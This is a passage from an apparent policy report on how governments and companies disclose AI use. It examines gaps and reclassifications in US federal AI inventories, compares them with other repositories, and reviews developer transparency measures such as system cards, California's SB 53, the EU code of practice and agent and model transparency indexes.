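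Like NASA's count, the Department of Energy's has swung. The department listed more uses in 2023, which it attributed to clearer rules on what counted as research. It listed fewer in 2024, then 340 in 2025, an increase of 330%. Some uses that agencies published in their own inventories were also missing from the government-wide list. Fu (2023) surveyed 239 federal agencies and found 182 such uses from four agencies, including 117 from Energy and 60 from NASA.

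Without NASA in either year, the federal total still rises by about 51%. Most agencies reported more uses than the year before, so some of the growth is probably real. The commercial form may also leave some of the growth out of the total, since uses that would have had their own entries in 2024 could move to a separate file in 2025. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that the rise was probably due to better reporting, new uses and NASA.

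### Comparing inventories with other records

Another way to test an inventory's coverage is to check whether an independent list of AI in the same country contains the same systems. For seven countries, Das and Guha compared the two multi-country repositories in their study, Public Sector Tech Watch and a combined collection from the Policy Innovation Lab and the US Agency for International Development. They found 490 candidate pairs by comparing titles, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions, then checked them by hand and accepted 81 as the same system or use case.

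They measured overlap with the Jaccard ratio, as they had when comparing forms, but counted shared records instead of shared fields. Norway had the highest overlap, at 0.245. Its national inventory has 179 records, Public Sector Tech Watch has 65 for Norway, and 48 appear in both, so the ratio is 48 / (179 + 65 − 48).

| Country | Records in national inventory | Records in the other repository | Verified matches | Jaccard overlap |
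|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 (Tech Watch) | 48 | 0.245 |
| France | 120 | 80 (Tech Watch) | 17 | 0.093 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 (Tech Watch) | 6 | 0.023 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 (Tech Watch) | 9 | 0.005 |
| United States | 3,611 | 10 (combined collection) | 1 | 0.0003 |

Das and Guha also compared the combined collection with the inventories of Mexico, the United Kingdom and Uruguay. They found no matches, but the collection held only two to four records for each of these countries.

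The low overlap is most striking in Britain, where the two lists are almost the same size but share only six verified records. Someone who read only the official inventory could miss well over a hundred cases that researchers had found elsewhere. The true overlap may be higher, since differences in names, language or level of detail could have hidden some matches. The lists were also compiled for different purposes. Pilots make up 40.9% of the systems in Public Sector Tech Watch, whereas 91% of those in the Dutch inventory are in operation. A low overlap therefore doesn't show that either list is wrong, but readers can get very different pictures of a country's AI depending on which list they use.

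Within one country, other official records might fill some of the gaps. *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (2026), by Emma Lurie and colleagues, which Das and colleagues describe, compared the US inventory with two other kinds of federal document. One is the system-of-records notice, a privacy notice that agencies publish when they keep files that staff can look up by a person's name or number. The other is the information-collection request, which agencies generally need before asking ten or more members of the public the same questions. These documents together could help an assessor work out whose data the benefits agency's records agent handles and where the data came from.

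Lurie and colleagues also matched inventory entries from 2024 with those from 2025. They identified three obstacles to following a system across years and types of record: systems lack persistent identifiers, records differ in how much they cover, and the inventory runs on an annual cycle. For example, a privacy notice covers a set of files that several AI tools may read. An assessor who found a notice for disability case files and an inventory entry for an "assistant that summarises case files" would have to guess whether they belonged together.

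## How risk classifications and blank answers remove information

An entry can stay in an inventory from one year to the next and still lose much of its useful content. Officials may move the AI use into a category with fewer questions, leave blank a field they filled in the year before, or replace a detailed answer with a vague one. Das and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often this happens, having compared what US agencies wrote about the same use in successive releases.

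### Telling a blank from a question that did not apply

Of the 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025, 1,162 rest on identical or nearly identical titles. For the remaining entries, Das and colleagues scored every possible pair within an agency from 0 to 1. Title similarity made up 72% of the score, description 20% and bureau 8%. An algorithm then paired the entries one to one to maximise the total score, and the first author reviewed the 186 pairs above a threshold and accepted 170. The scores alone could not have determined which pairs were the same use. The reviewer accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", which scored 0.51, but rejected "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48.

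The matches appear fairly reliable. The team traced 150 uses across all three releases, using their 2024 entries to connect 2023 to 2025. Matching 2023 directly to 2025 gave the same link for 143 of them and a conflicting link for only one.

Empty cells were harder to interpret, because an agency might have omitted a required answer or might not have had to give one. For each entry and question, the team read that year's instructions and labelled the answer as required, not required, optional or impossible to determine. They separately recorded whether the agency had answered, written "no" or "not applicable", left the field blank, marked it as unknown or withheld it. In 2025, for example, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had to report whether its GE Logiq E10 ultrasound scanner involved personal information, because the scanner was in use. It left the field blank, which is a reporting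 omission. It did not have to report on an impact assessment, because it had classed the scanner as not high-impact.

Counts of blank answers can mislead if they don't account for whether an answer was required. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that 63% of the Department of Homeland Security's 2024 entries did not label their use of personal information. Most of these were new or retired projects, and the 2024 rules required an answer only for uses in implementation or operation, so many of the blanks probably broke no rule. One blank can also make others impossible to interpret. The Department of Commerce did not state whether a GitHub Copilot project relied solely on a common commercial product, so it was unclear whether the project was exempt from the question on personal information.

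Das and colleagues compared answers only where the rules required one in both years. This makes the comparison fair but leaves little evidence on safeguards. Agencies had to report in both years how they obtained the system for 548 matched uses, but had to report on an impact assessment for only 26. Seventeen of those 26 had an answer in both years, and nine had one only in the earlier year. The 2023 release came without definitions of who had to answer what, so this part of the study covers only the last two releases.

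The study is also limited because it relies on what agencies published rather than on observation of their work. It may have failed to match uses that agencies renamed or changed substantially. The coding records whether a field has an answer, not whether the answer is adequate, so a promise to identify risks later counts the same as a list of risks.

### Which entries face the questions on risk

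Agencies have to answer the 2025 form's nine risk questions only for uses that are both high-impact and fully deployed, a restriction that Das and colleagues call "gating". Agencies classify their own uses and report the stage of deployment, so they also determine whether the questions apply. The 2024 form similarly restricted questions to uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety.

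The current categories come from a memorandum by the director of OMB, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, biometric identification by law enforcement and decisions on continued eligibility for benefits. An official can decide that a particular listed use does not meet the definition of high-impact, but must then notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The agency must also publish a summary of the decision and the reason for it, as far as law and policy allow. In the inventory, the agency must add a justification when it labels a use "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", but not when it labels a use simply "not high-impact".

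Officials could put the benefits agency's records agent in any of the three categories. Its edits affect files that caseworkers use to decide eligibility, so officials might first presume it is high-impact. They could then argue that caseworkers make the decisions and the agent only keeps the files in order. If the chief AI officer accepts that argument, the agency must give one justification but doesn't have to answer the nine questions on risk. If officials never connect the agent with eligibility, they may choose "not high-impact" and don't have to explain why.

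The classification therefore depends largely on whether an AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, pointed out that AI often informs a person within a larger process. In her view, it can be very hard to tell whether an output is the principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process. Under Vought's memorandum, a use can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision, but AI can also contribute to a decision in one of the 15 groups without being its principal basis.

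Tools that sort or prioritise cases fall close to this line. Das and colleagues found that agencies classed almost half of them as high-impact. For the rest, a person still makes each final decision, but the tool has already influenced which cases get a quick decision and which get a close look.

### Uses that left the highest category

Most matched uses kept an equivalent classification when the categories changed. The table, based on figures from Das and colleagues, shows how the matched uses were classified after the change.

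| Classification in 2024 | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed but not high-impact | Not high-impact | Blank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affecting rights, safety or both | 228 | 16 | 28 | 0 | 272 |
| Affecting neither | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 | 1,045 |
| Blank or other | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 15 |

About one in six of the uses in the first row (44 of 272) left the highest category. Agencies had to justify moving 16 of them to "presumed but not". The other 28 moved to "not high-impact", a bigger change in classification that required no justification, and agencies gave no reason for 18 of them, including all of VA's.

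Some of these moves may be correct, because the criteria changed along with the label. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* noted that the new examples no longer mentioned election integrity or copying a person's voice or likeness without consent. Thirteen uses also moved up, from affecting neither rights nor safety to high-impact. The middle category added some information, because 44 of its 61 matched uses had been in the lowest group the year before, which required no explanation.

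Across the whole 2025 inventory, 109 of the 110 entries in the middle category had a justification, but there were only 69 distinct texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in that category, repeating the definition of high-impact AI and denying that it applied. For one of them, LexisNexis Accurint, the department described the outputs identically in 2024 and 2025 but changed the classification from "rights-impacting" to "presumed but not". It had left the question on an impact assessment blank in 2024, and in 2025 it no longer had to answer.

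Other agencies gave more specific reasons. Customs and Border Protection wrote that its facial matching for airline check-in was optional for travellers. Homeland Security officials wrote that results from another tool could serve only as investigative leads, but did not explain how analysts weigh a match. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the department put 46 of its active uses in the middle category in January 2026, almost as many as the 51 it classed as high-impact. One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department reasoned that the tool's outputs were limited to standardised address data. That claim is specific enough for a reader to dispute by asking what officers do with the addresses.

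Similar uses also received different classifications. PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, was classed as "rights-impacting" in both of its 2024 entries. In 2025, the Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. VA classed its Vivid iq ultrasound scanner as high-impact but not the Vivid E80, E90 and E95, and explained neither choice. It reported the same output for both entries and had put both in the highest category the year before.

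FedScoop reported that high-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, compared with roughly 16% for the equivalent categories in 2024. This drop is weak evidence of reclassification, because the number of uses in the highest category rose from 351 to 445 while the total inventory grew faster. Part of the drop comes from NASA's 425 entries, only one of which is high-impact. Without them, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

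### What gating saves

Vought asks agencies to manage risk in proportion to what they expect from the intended use, partly to reduce unnecessary burden. If OMB had asked the nine questions about all 3,611 entries, agencies would have had to give about 32,500 answers. They had to give only about 2,000, because only about 230 entries were both high-impact and deployed. Many of the extra answers would have been of little use. A team that is still building a tool has no experience of monitoring to report, and few readers would be interested in an impact assessment for software that sorts help-desk tickets.

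In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) accepts that agencies need room to judge what is high-impact in context, because a clinical tool and a benefits tool can cause different kinds of harm. But Langevin objects to letting each agency also devise its own procedures, since a small one may lack the staff to run them. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, for instance, was still working out how its AI governance body would operate.

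Both arguments are compatible with requiring agencies to explain why a use leaves the highest category. Among the matched uses, that requirement would have added 18 short answers. The gate also depends on the classification being right, and a reader who doubts the classification would want to see the answers that the gate removes.

The answers required for high-impact systems can be quite informative. Homeland Security classed Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces or fingerprints, as high-impact. FedScoop reported from the January inventory that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used the app since May 2025 without finishing an impact assessment, and had not yet established an adequate fail-safe or an appeal process. The department would not have had to publish any of this if it had put the app in the middle category, as it did with ELITE.

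### Blank answers and agency habits

The inventories have contained blanks and errors from the start. When GAO audited those for fiscal 2022, it found that only five of 20 agencies had given comprehensive information on every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some had omitted the stage of development or whether the entry could be released, and two had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. GAO recommended that all 15 correct their inventories. Homeland Security responded with its 2023 inventory, but GAO still found gaps in it. In a separate report on the department, GAO recommended that it add steps to verify the accuracy of its entries, and the department agreed.

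The longer 2024 form brought more answers. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* examined an early version of that year's inventory, in which agencies had flagged 227 uses as affecting rights or safety. For at least 25 of these, agencies reported that no documentation existed on the data behind the model. For another 51, they did not answer. An assessor can act on a report that documentation is missing, because it shows that the agency may be unable to check how the supplier trained the system. When an agency does not answer, the assessor can't tell whether it has thorough documentation or none.

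Agencies left fewer required answers blank in 2025 than in 2024, but individual departments changed sharply in opposite directions. Das and colleagues compared the answers to four questions required for the same uses in both years. The Justice Department supplied 89% of the answers added in 2025, and VA accounted for 84% of those that went blank. The Justice Department left the question on personal information blank for every entry that required it in 2024 and for none in 2025. VA answered the question for nearly all its entries in 2024 and for none of 159 in 2025. That change almost certainly comes from how staff completed the form rather than from changes to 159 separate systems.

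The same habits affect the questions on risk. Among deployed high-impact entries in 2025, 102 (44.9%) had no answer on potential impacts, and 94 of those belonged to VA. Without those 94 entries, the share of blanks drops to about 6%, so the 44.9% figure is accurate for the file but poorly reflects how a typical agency behaved.

Some completed fields are no more informative than blank ones. In many entries, the Justice Department answered every question on safeguards by stating that the case owner had relied on the department's AI governance practices. For a résumé-screening tool already in use, Homeland Security wrote that an impact assessment would identify its potential impacts. Its entry for the Passenger Security Assessment Model was more useful. Officials named false positives, false negatives and the possibility that bias would single out certain types of traveller, but they did not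 explain how anyone would notice a missed detection.

### Two entries across two releases

Blank answers removed information about VA's Care Assessment Needs Score. In 2024, officials described its data, including medical conditions, laboratory results, medications and social history. They also reported that the model used race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as features, and that it involved no personally identifiable information. In 2025 they left all three questions blank, although Das and colleagues found no sign that the system had changed.

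An assessor with the 2024 entry could have asked whether the score was equally accurate for each of those groups. They could also have questioned the answer on personal information, which is hard to reconcile with a score built from patients' medical histories. Someone with only the 2025 entry wouldn't know to raise either issue.

With Hurricane Score, officials rewrote the answers instead of removing them. ICE used this tool to assess people who remained in the community while their immigration cases were pending. It gave each person a score from one to five, with a higher score meaning a greater estimated chance that the person would abscond, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). In their 2025 entry, officials acknowledged that a wrong score could make the conditions they set for a person tighter or looser. Das and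 colleagues found several differences from the year before:

- In 2024 officials named two sources of error, false positives and bias, and described tests to deal with both. In 2025 they mentioned only false positives.
- Country of origin was on the list of demographic features in 2024 and missing in 2025.
- In 2024 officials reported an established process for contesting an outcome. In 2025 they reported that the law precluded an appeal.
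- The 2025 entry described the score as one of many factors in managing a case.

ICE did not explain the differences between the two entries. It may have retrained the model without country of origin, or an official may have left the feature off the list. The people scored may have lost a way to contest the result, or the first entry may have been wrong to say they had one. The entries do not show which of these happened, although the consequences for the people scored would be very different.

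### Four explanations for a missing answer

Das and colleagues identify four reasons why an answer on governance can disappear between releases. Only the last reflects a change in what the government does with AI, but all four look the same in the latest public file. A reader who also has the older file and both sets of instructions can distinguish them somewhat better.

| Why the answer vanished | Example | What a reader can check |
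|---|---|---|
| OMB dropped the question | The 2024 form asked whether certain AI could act without direct human involvement. The 2025 form does not. | The questions on both forms |
| The agency reclassified the use | VA no longer has to report safeguards for its Vivid E80, E90 and E95 scanners. | The classification in both files, if the entries can be matched |
| The agency left the answer blank | VA described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score in 2024 but not in 2025. | Whether the rules still required an answer |
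| The system changed | ICE may have removed country of origin from Hurricane Score. | Nothing in the inventory; only the agency can confirm it |

Blank answers complicate the third check because an agency may have neglected a required answer or may still be working on it. In 2025 agencies had a reason to be late. Vought had given them until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum safeguards in place for high-impact uses, and they published their inventories in January, before that deadline.

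### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had to stop any high-impact use that did not meet the requirements by the deadline, unless they had waived those requirements. OMB told agencies to update their public inventories to reflect compliance, but its instructions do not require them to mark what they changed. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the results at 28 agencies that its reporters contacted.

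VA filled in all nine fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which exempted them from the requirements. The total of 94 matches the number of VA entries in the study with no answer on potential impacts, so the department seems to have dealt with every one. But those answers are in VA's own inventory. GovExec reported that OMB last updated the government-wide file on 14 April, and Das and colleagues still found the blanks in the copy they analysed. Anyone who relied on that file would conclude that VA had nothing to report about the risks of tools that help doctors examine colonoscopies and breast scans.

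FedScoop found that other agencies complied in part or changed their risk classifications. NASA told reporters that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its updated inventory showed that nobody had completed an independent review. The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact. The change may well have corrected an overcautious first judgement, since many offices use Copilot for routine writing, or it might have been a way to avoid the deadline. Readers cannot tell which from the new label alone. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates.

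In its July update, Homeland Security filled in most of the answers on risk for its high-impact uses, and some entries improved a good deal. FedScoop quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who called the entry for ICE's real-time translation tool "what a good disclosure looks like" because it named the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. The same entry gave June 2025 as the tool's start date. In January, the department had still listed the tool as pre-deployment, even though it was already being used in immigration interviews.

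The department also lowered some classifications. Customs and Border Protection moved its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool to "presumed but not high-impact", gave no reason and deleted the answers on risk that it had published in January. The rules no longer required those answers, but they did not require the agency to delete them. The department did give a reason for downgrading a database that officers search when screening visa applications. One tool moved up when the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) reclassified its Answer Engine as high-impact and supplied information on its safeguards.

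A change of stage can remove information just as a change of classification can. ICE had listed its licence-plate tool as operational since September 2025. In July it moved the tool back to the pilot stage without explanation and removed all the answers on safeguards, each of which had read "in-progress". Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them, among other conditions. The inventory has no field showing whether the licence-plate tool meets those conditions.

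Four uses were newly marked as retired, including Hurricane Score, which ICE had introduced in 2019, and the résumé-screening tool, which it had introduced only in January. The entry for AskTSA, an assistant that had helped staff sort and summarise customers' queries since December 2024, disappeared altogether, so readers now need the January file to know that the entry existed. AskTSA may reappear in the next annual inventory, because OMB requires agencies to list discontinued uses there as retired, but OMB also lets agencies delete entries that no longer meet the criteria for inclusion.

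## What companies disclose about the AI they sell and use

Officials leave some facts out of inventories because nobody has given them the information. The benefits agency's records agent runs on a model that a company trained, hosts and updates. That company, the developer, knows what the model is and how it performed in tests, but often does not know what customers use it for. The agency is an adopter, as is any private firm that buys AI for its own work. Adopters know the task, the staff and the people affected, but may know little about the model. Developers and adopters write different documents for different readers, and an outsider who wants to assess a running system needs information from both.

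### Developers' documents and their readers

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model or product to describe its tests, known risks and safeguards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the card for ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites for its user. OpenAI reported tests on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), invented facts, fairness, cyberattacks and weapons, among other things. Developers have mostly decided for themselves what to include in their system cards.

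California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, sets minimum disclosures for developers of AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The law firm DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the full text. When developers release a new model or substantially modify an old one, they must publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use, along with their website and a way to contact them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements by including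 all of this information in a system card.

"Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A records agent that stopped the wrong people's benefits would not meet that threshold, so a developer could comply fully without testing for that kind of error. The law does cover some updates, because a substantial modification requires a new report. But large developers set their own criteria for "substantial", much as British departments decide which changes to a tool are "substantive".

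In the European Union, developers can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models: Transparency Chapter* (2025) to meet their documentation duties under the AI Act. The code includes a form that marks whether each item is intended for the AI Office, which supervises developers for the Commission, for national authorities, or for companies that build the model into their own AI systems. All three can learn the model's name, its public versions and its general architecture. Only the AI Office and national authorities can learn how the developer trained the model and why it made its main design choices. Only the AI Office gets the exact number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), while the others get a range.

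This form covers versions better than the Californian report. Developers must update the documentation when they release a new version, and keep the old documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. A company that builds on the model can ask for further information it needs, and should normally get an answer within 14 days. The supplier of the records agent could therefore learn a good deal about the model inside it. The form is not meant for an agency that bought the finished agent, so the agency would depend on what its supplier passed on.

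On the form, developers also list the types of system their model could go into, but not the systems it has gone into. Even the AI Office could not use the form to find every benefits agency that relies on a particular model.

| Document | Contents | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Tests, risks and safeguards, largely at the developer's choice | Anyone |
| Californian transparency report | Release date, languages, outputs, intended uses and restrictions; for large developers, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Anyone, except for passages the developer may redact |
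| Californian summary on internal use | Catastrophic risks from a large developer's own use of its models | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| EU model documentation | Versions, architecture, training, data, energy and intended uses | Authorities on request; companies that build on the model receive part of it |
| EU training summary | A summary of the content used for training | Anyone |

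The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice encourages developers to consider publishing their documentation but does not require it. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored leading developers on how much they make public. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) draws on the history of social media to explain why they use a fixed list of questions. Social media platforms chose what to report, so they could leave out unflattering information, and readers could not easily compare them. When EU law required specific figures, X reported more than 2,000 content moderators who worked in English as a primary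 language and at most two for languages such as Polish, Dutch and Italian.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, scores companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these prepared their own reports, and the team compiled reports for the other six from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their clarifications and new disclosures raised scores by almost ten points on average.

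The final average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies satisfied only 15% of the indicators on the properties of their training data, 25% of those on usage data, 26% on computing resources and 29% on impact, which includes the products and customers that rely on a model. They satisfied 69% of the indicators on release practices and the same share on acceptable-use policies.

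The fall from an average of 58 in 2024 is weaker evidence of lost transparency than Wan and colleagues take it to be. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team deliberately made others stricter. Half as many companies submitted their own reports as in 2024, and companies that do so tend to score higher. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

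The individual indicators are a better guide to the four facts about a running system than the overall score, which also depends heavily on things like training data and water use. All 13 companies publish a change log, so outsiders can learn something about how often systems are updated. Six of them, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, do not explain how they number and retire versions, which makes it harder to tell which version a log entry describes. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic model information, such as size and architecture. Many had published a model card or technical report that lacked these details.

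Companies disclose even less about where their models are used. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, still got full marks for usage data, probably because a developer can earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming who holds it. Writer and IBM both reported that the companies deploying their models do not tell them enough about how much they use the models or for what. Anthropic has published analyses of how people use its model, one of them based on a million consumer conversations. These show common tasks, but an assessor would also need to know which organisations were running the model and with what permissions.

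### What thirty agents' developers made public

The AI Agent Index covers products rather than models, so it comes closer to describing the running system. Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then selected 30. Each had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls of its own in pursuit of a broad goal, make changes on a computer, and adapt to different tasks. It also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without software engineering, and to have either wide public interest or a prominent developer, such as one worth at least $1 billion. These rules exclude specialised agents, so a product made only for benefits offices would not qualify.

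The 30 agents are 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each, using only public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behaved. They wrote "none found" where they found no public information and "none" where they confirmed that a feature did not exist. A blank cell in a government inventory could mean either. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

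| Subject | What the researchers found in public documents |
|---|---|
| Underlying model | Most agents use the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Nine of the 30 let customers choose between providers. |
| Autonomy | Browser agents act with the least supervision. On six business platforms, deployed agents can respond to an event, such as a new email, without a person taking part. |
| Tools | Twenty agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Eight of the 13 business platforms can act through customer databases and update records. |
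| Stopping | Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that act autonomously have none. |
| Safety tests | Developers of 25 agents disclose no internal safety results. For 23, there is no information on outside testing. |

The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Most of these gaps concerned safety or how agents behave towards websites and other people. Of the 240 fields on safety, 135 had no public information. Developers usually explain what an agent can do, since customers need to know that before they buy it, but say much less about how it fails. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that, of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy, only four have had safety evaluations of the agent itself published. These are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that also train the underlying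 model.

Even a thorough product record does not fully describe a particular installation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. Its entry for the underlying model reads "Any Claude model", because the default depends on the subscription and users can pick another. Its autonomy also varies with its settings. In one mode it works much like a chatbot, while in another it edits files and runs commands without asking. An inventory entry that named Claude Code would therefore narrow down the model class and autonomy level but not identify either.

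For platforms that let customers build agents, the Index records the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. This gives an assessor a rough upper limit on what an agent built there can do. If the benefits agency had named such a platform in its entry, a reader could look up whether the platform can update records, then ask whether the agency had enabled that. Products in this market change quickly, but the Index describes them as of 31 December 2025. It records only the months of a product's first release and latest update, so it can't show how often the product changes.

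### Companies that use AI

Much less is public about private adopters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025 and 70% used generative AI in at least one part of their business, though the use of agents was still at an early stage. Such figures show how far AI has spread, but not which companies use which systems.

Government inventories show that connection for many public bodies, but private firms rarely have to disclose anything similar. Even China's filing system covers only services for the public, so it would not normally include a bank's internal tool for reviewing loan files.

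Listed companies describe their business in annual reports and other filings with securities regulators. These are written for investors, who want to know what might affect profits. Suppose an insurer writes that it "uses generative AI to speed up claims, which exposes it to errors and regulatory change". An investor would learn that the company depends on the technology and sees some risk in it, but someone with a claim would learn none of the four facts. The sentence would be accurate whether the insurer had a tool that drafts letters for staff to check or an agent that rejects claims by itself. Adding the supplier's name would help only a little.

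People who deal with such an agent may not learn that it is AI. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent tells them by default. Developers of business platforms generally leave this to the customer, which would be the insurer in the example.

An outsider could also try to identify adopters from what developers disclose. Wan and colleagues asked developers for the five largest businesses that use their flagship model and their five largest government contracts. Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI scored zero on the group of questions about impact, which includes these two. Even a complete answer would cover only the largest customers, so it would be of little use to someone investigating a medium-sized insurer or a local benefits office.

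### How knowledge divides along the supply chain

Many agents have more than two companies behind them. HubSpot, a maker of business software, offers a platform called Breeze on which customers set up agents by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues examined it as one of three case studies, and their account shows who is in a position to know each fact:

- **OpenAI** supplies the models and knows how it trained and tested them.
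- **HubSpot** runs the platform, which selects an OpenAI model automatically. It knows what tools the platform offers, but may see only part of what a customer does with them.
- **The customer** writes the instructions, gives the agent its permissions and decides which actions need approval. It can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

Actions that a customer creates require approval by default, but an agent triggered by a data change can run in the background without approval. An assessor would therefore need the customer's settings to know a Breeze agent's autonomy level, and neither OpenAI nor HubSpot publishes those settings. HubSpot has hired an outside firm to try to break into the system but has not released the method or the results.

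The same division affects public agencies. Salesforce, whose agent platform the IRS uses, generally offers safeguards as optional modules, and Staufer and colleagues found little information about protections that are always on. Salesforce's documents could show which safeguards were available to the IRS, but only the IRS could confirm which ones it switched on.

The problem is smaller when a single company makes the product, although controlling more of the system does not make good disclosure likely. OpenAI controls the model in ChatGPT Agent, the software around it and the virtual computer it works on, so it can test and describe them together. Users still decide which websites and accounts the agent may enter. Perplexity likewise controls its Comet browser and can see where the agent operates, but the researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet or results from outside testing.

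When several companies are involved, a reader can combine their records only if the adopter names the product, model and version and states which permissions it granted, and the developer publishes test results for that version. Both can currently meet their obligations without doing this. A developer's California report does not have to identify any customers, and a US agency can complete its inventory form by naming a vendor and a broad technique.

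### Reasons for withholding, and the facts they cover

Some companies told Wan and colleagues why they did not take part in the Index. One said its team was too busy, another that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and a third that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses. The third reason is hard to accept, since the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers also take on some of a model's risks, so they have good reason to ask about them.

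Companies have stronger reasons to protect training methods and data. Developers have invested heavily in computing power and may regard details of how they use it as a competitive advantage. Several also face copyright lawsuits, which discourage them from listing the works they trained on. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that both concerns came up in the debate over a US bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for the largest models. Its lead Democratic sponsor, Don Beyer, said companies should not have to give away their "secret sauce". Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, objected that the bill seemed designed more to create "further avenues for litigation" than to improve transparency.

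Wan and colleagues argue from IBM's score that secrecy is largely a choice. The score does show that a company can publish nearly everything on their list and stay in business. But IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million in total, and it gave the model's weights away. A company that has spent far more on a model and keeps the weights private has more to lose by explaining how it built it. This would fit the study's finding that developers reveal least about the models thought to have used the most computing power.

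These reasons barely apply to three of the four facts about a running system. Publishing a model's name and version reveals almost nothing about how its developer trained it, and Britain's business department has named GPT-5 in a public record. An adopter might want to hide its choice of supplier from competitors, or its contract might forbid it to name one. Those concerns could justify some omissions by private firms, but they are weaker arguments for public agencies, which routinely name their vendors. As for how often models are updated, all 13 developers in the Index already publish change logs, so they evidently see little harm in reporting at least some changes.

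Companies may avoid disclosing how autonomous their AI is because of liability. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers publish less about risks than about capabilities partly because customers who suffer harm could use information about risks in court. Only four of the 13 developers evaluated risks before release and published the results at release, while 12 published results on capabilities. An insurer might also hesitate to state that nobody reviews its agent's decisions, because a rejected claimant could cite the statement. But withholding this information would hurt the claimant, who would need it to challenge the decision.

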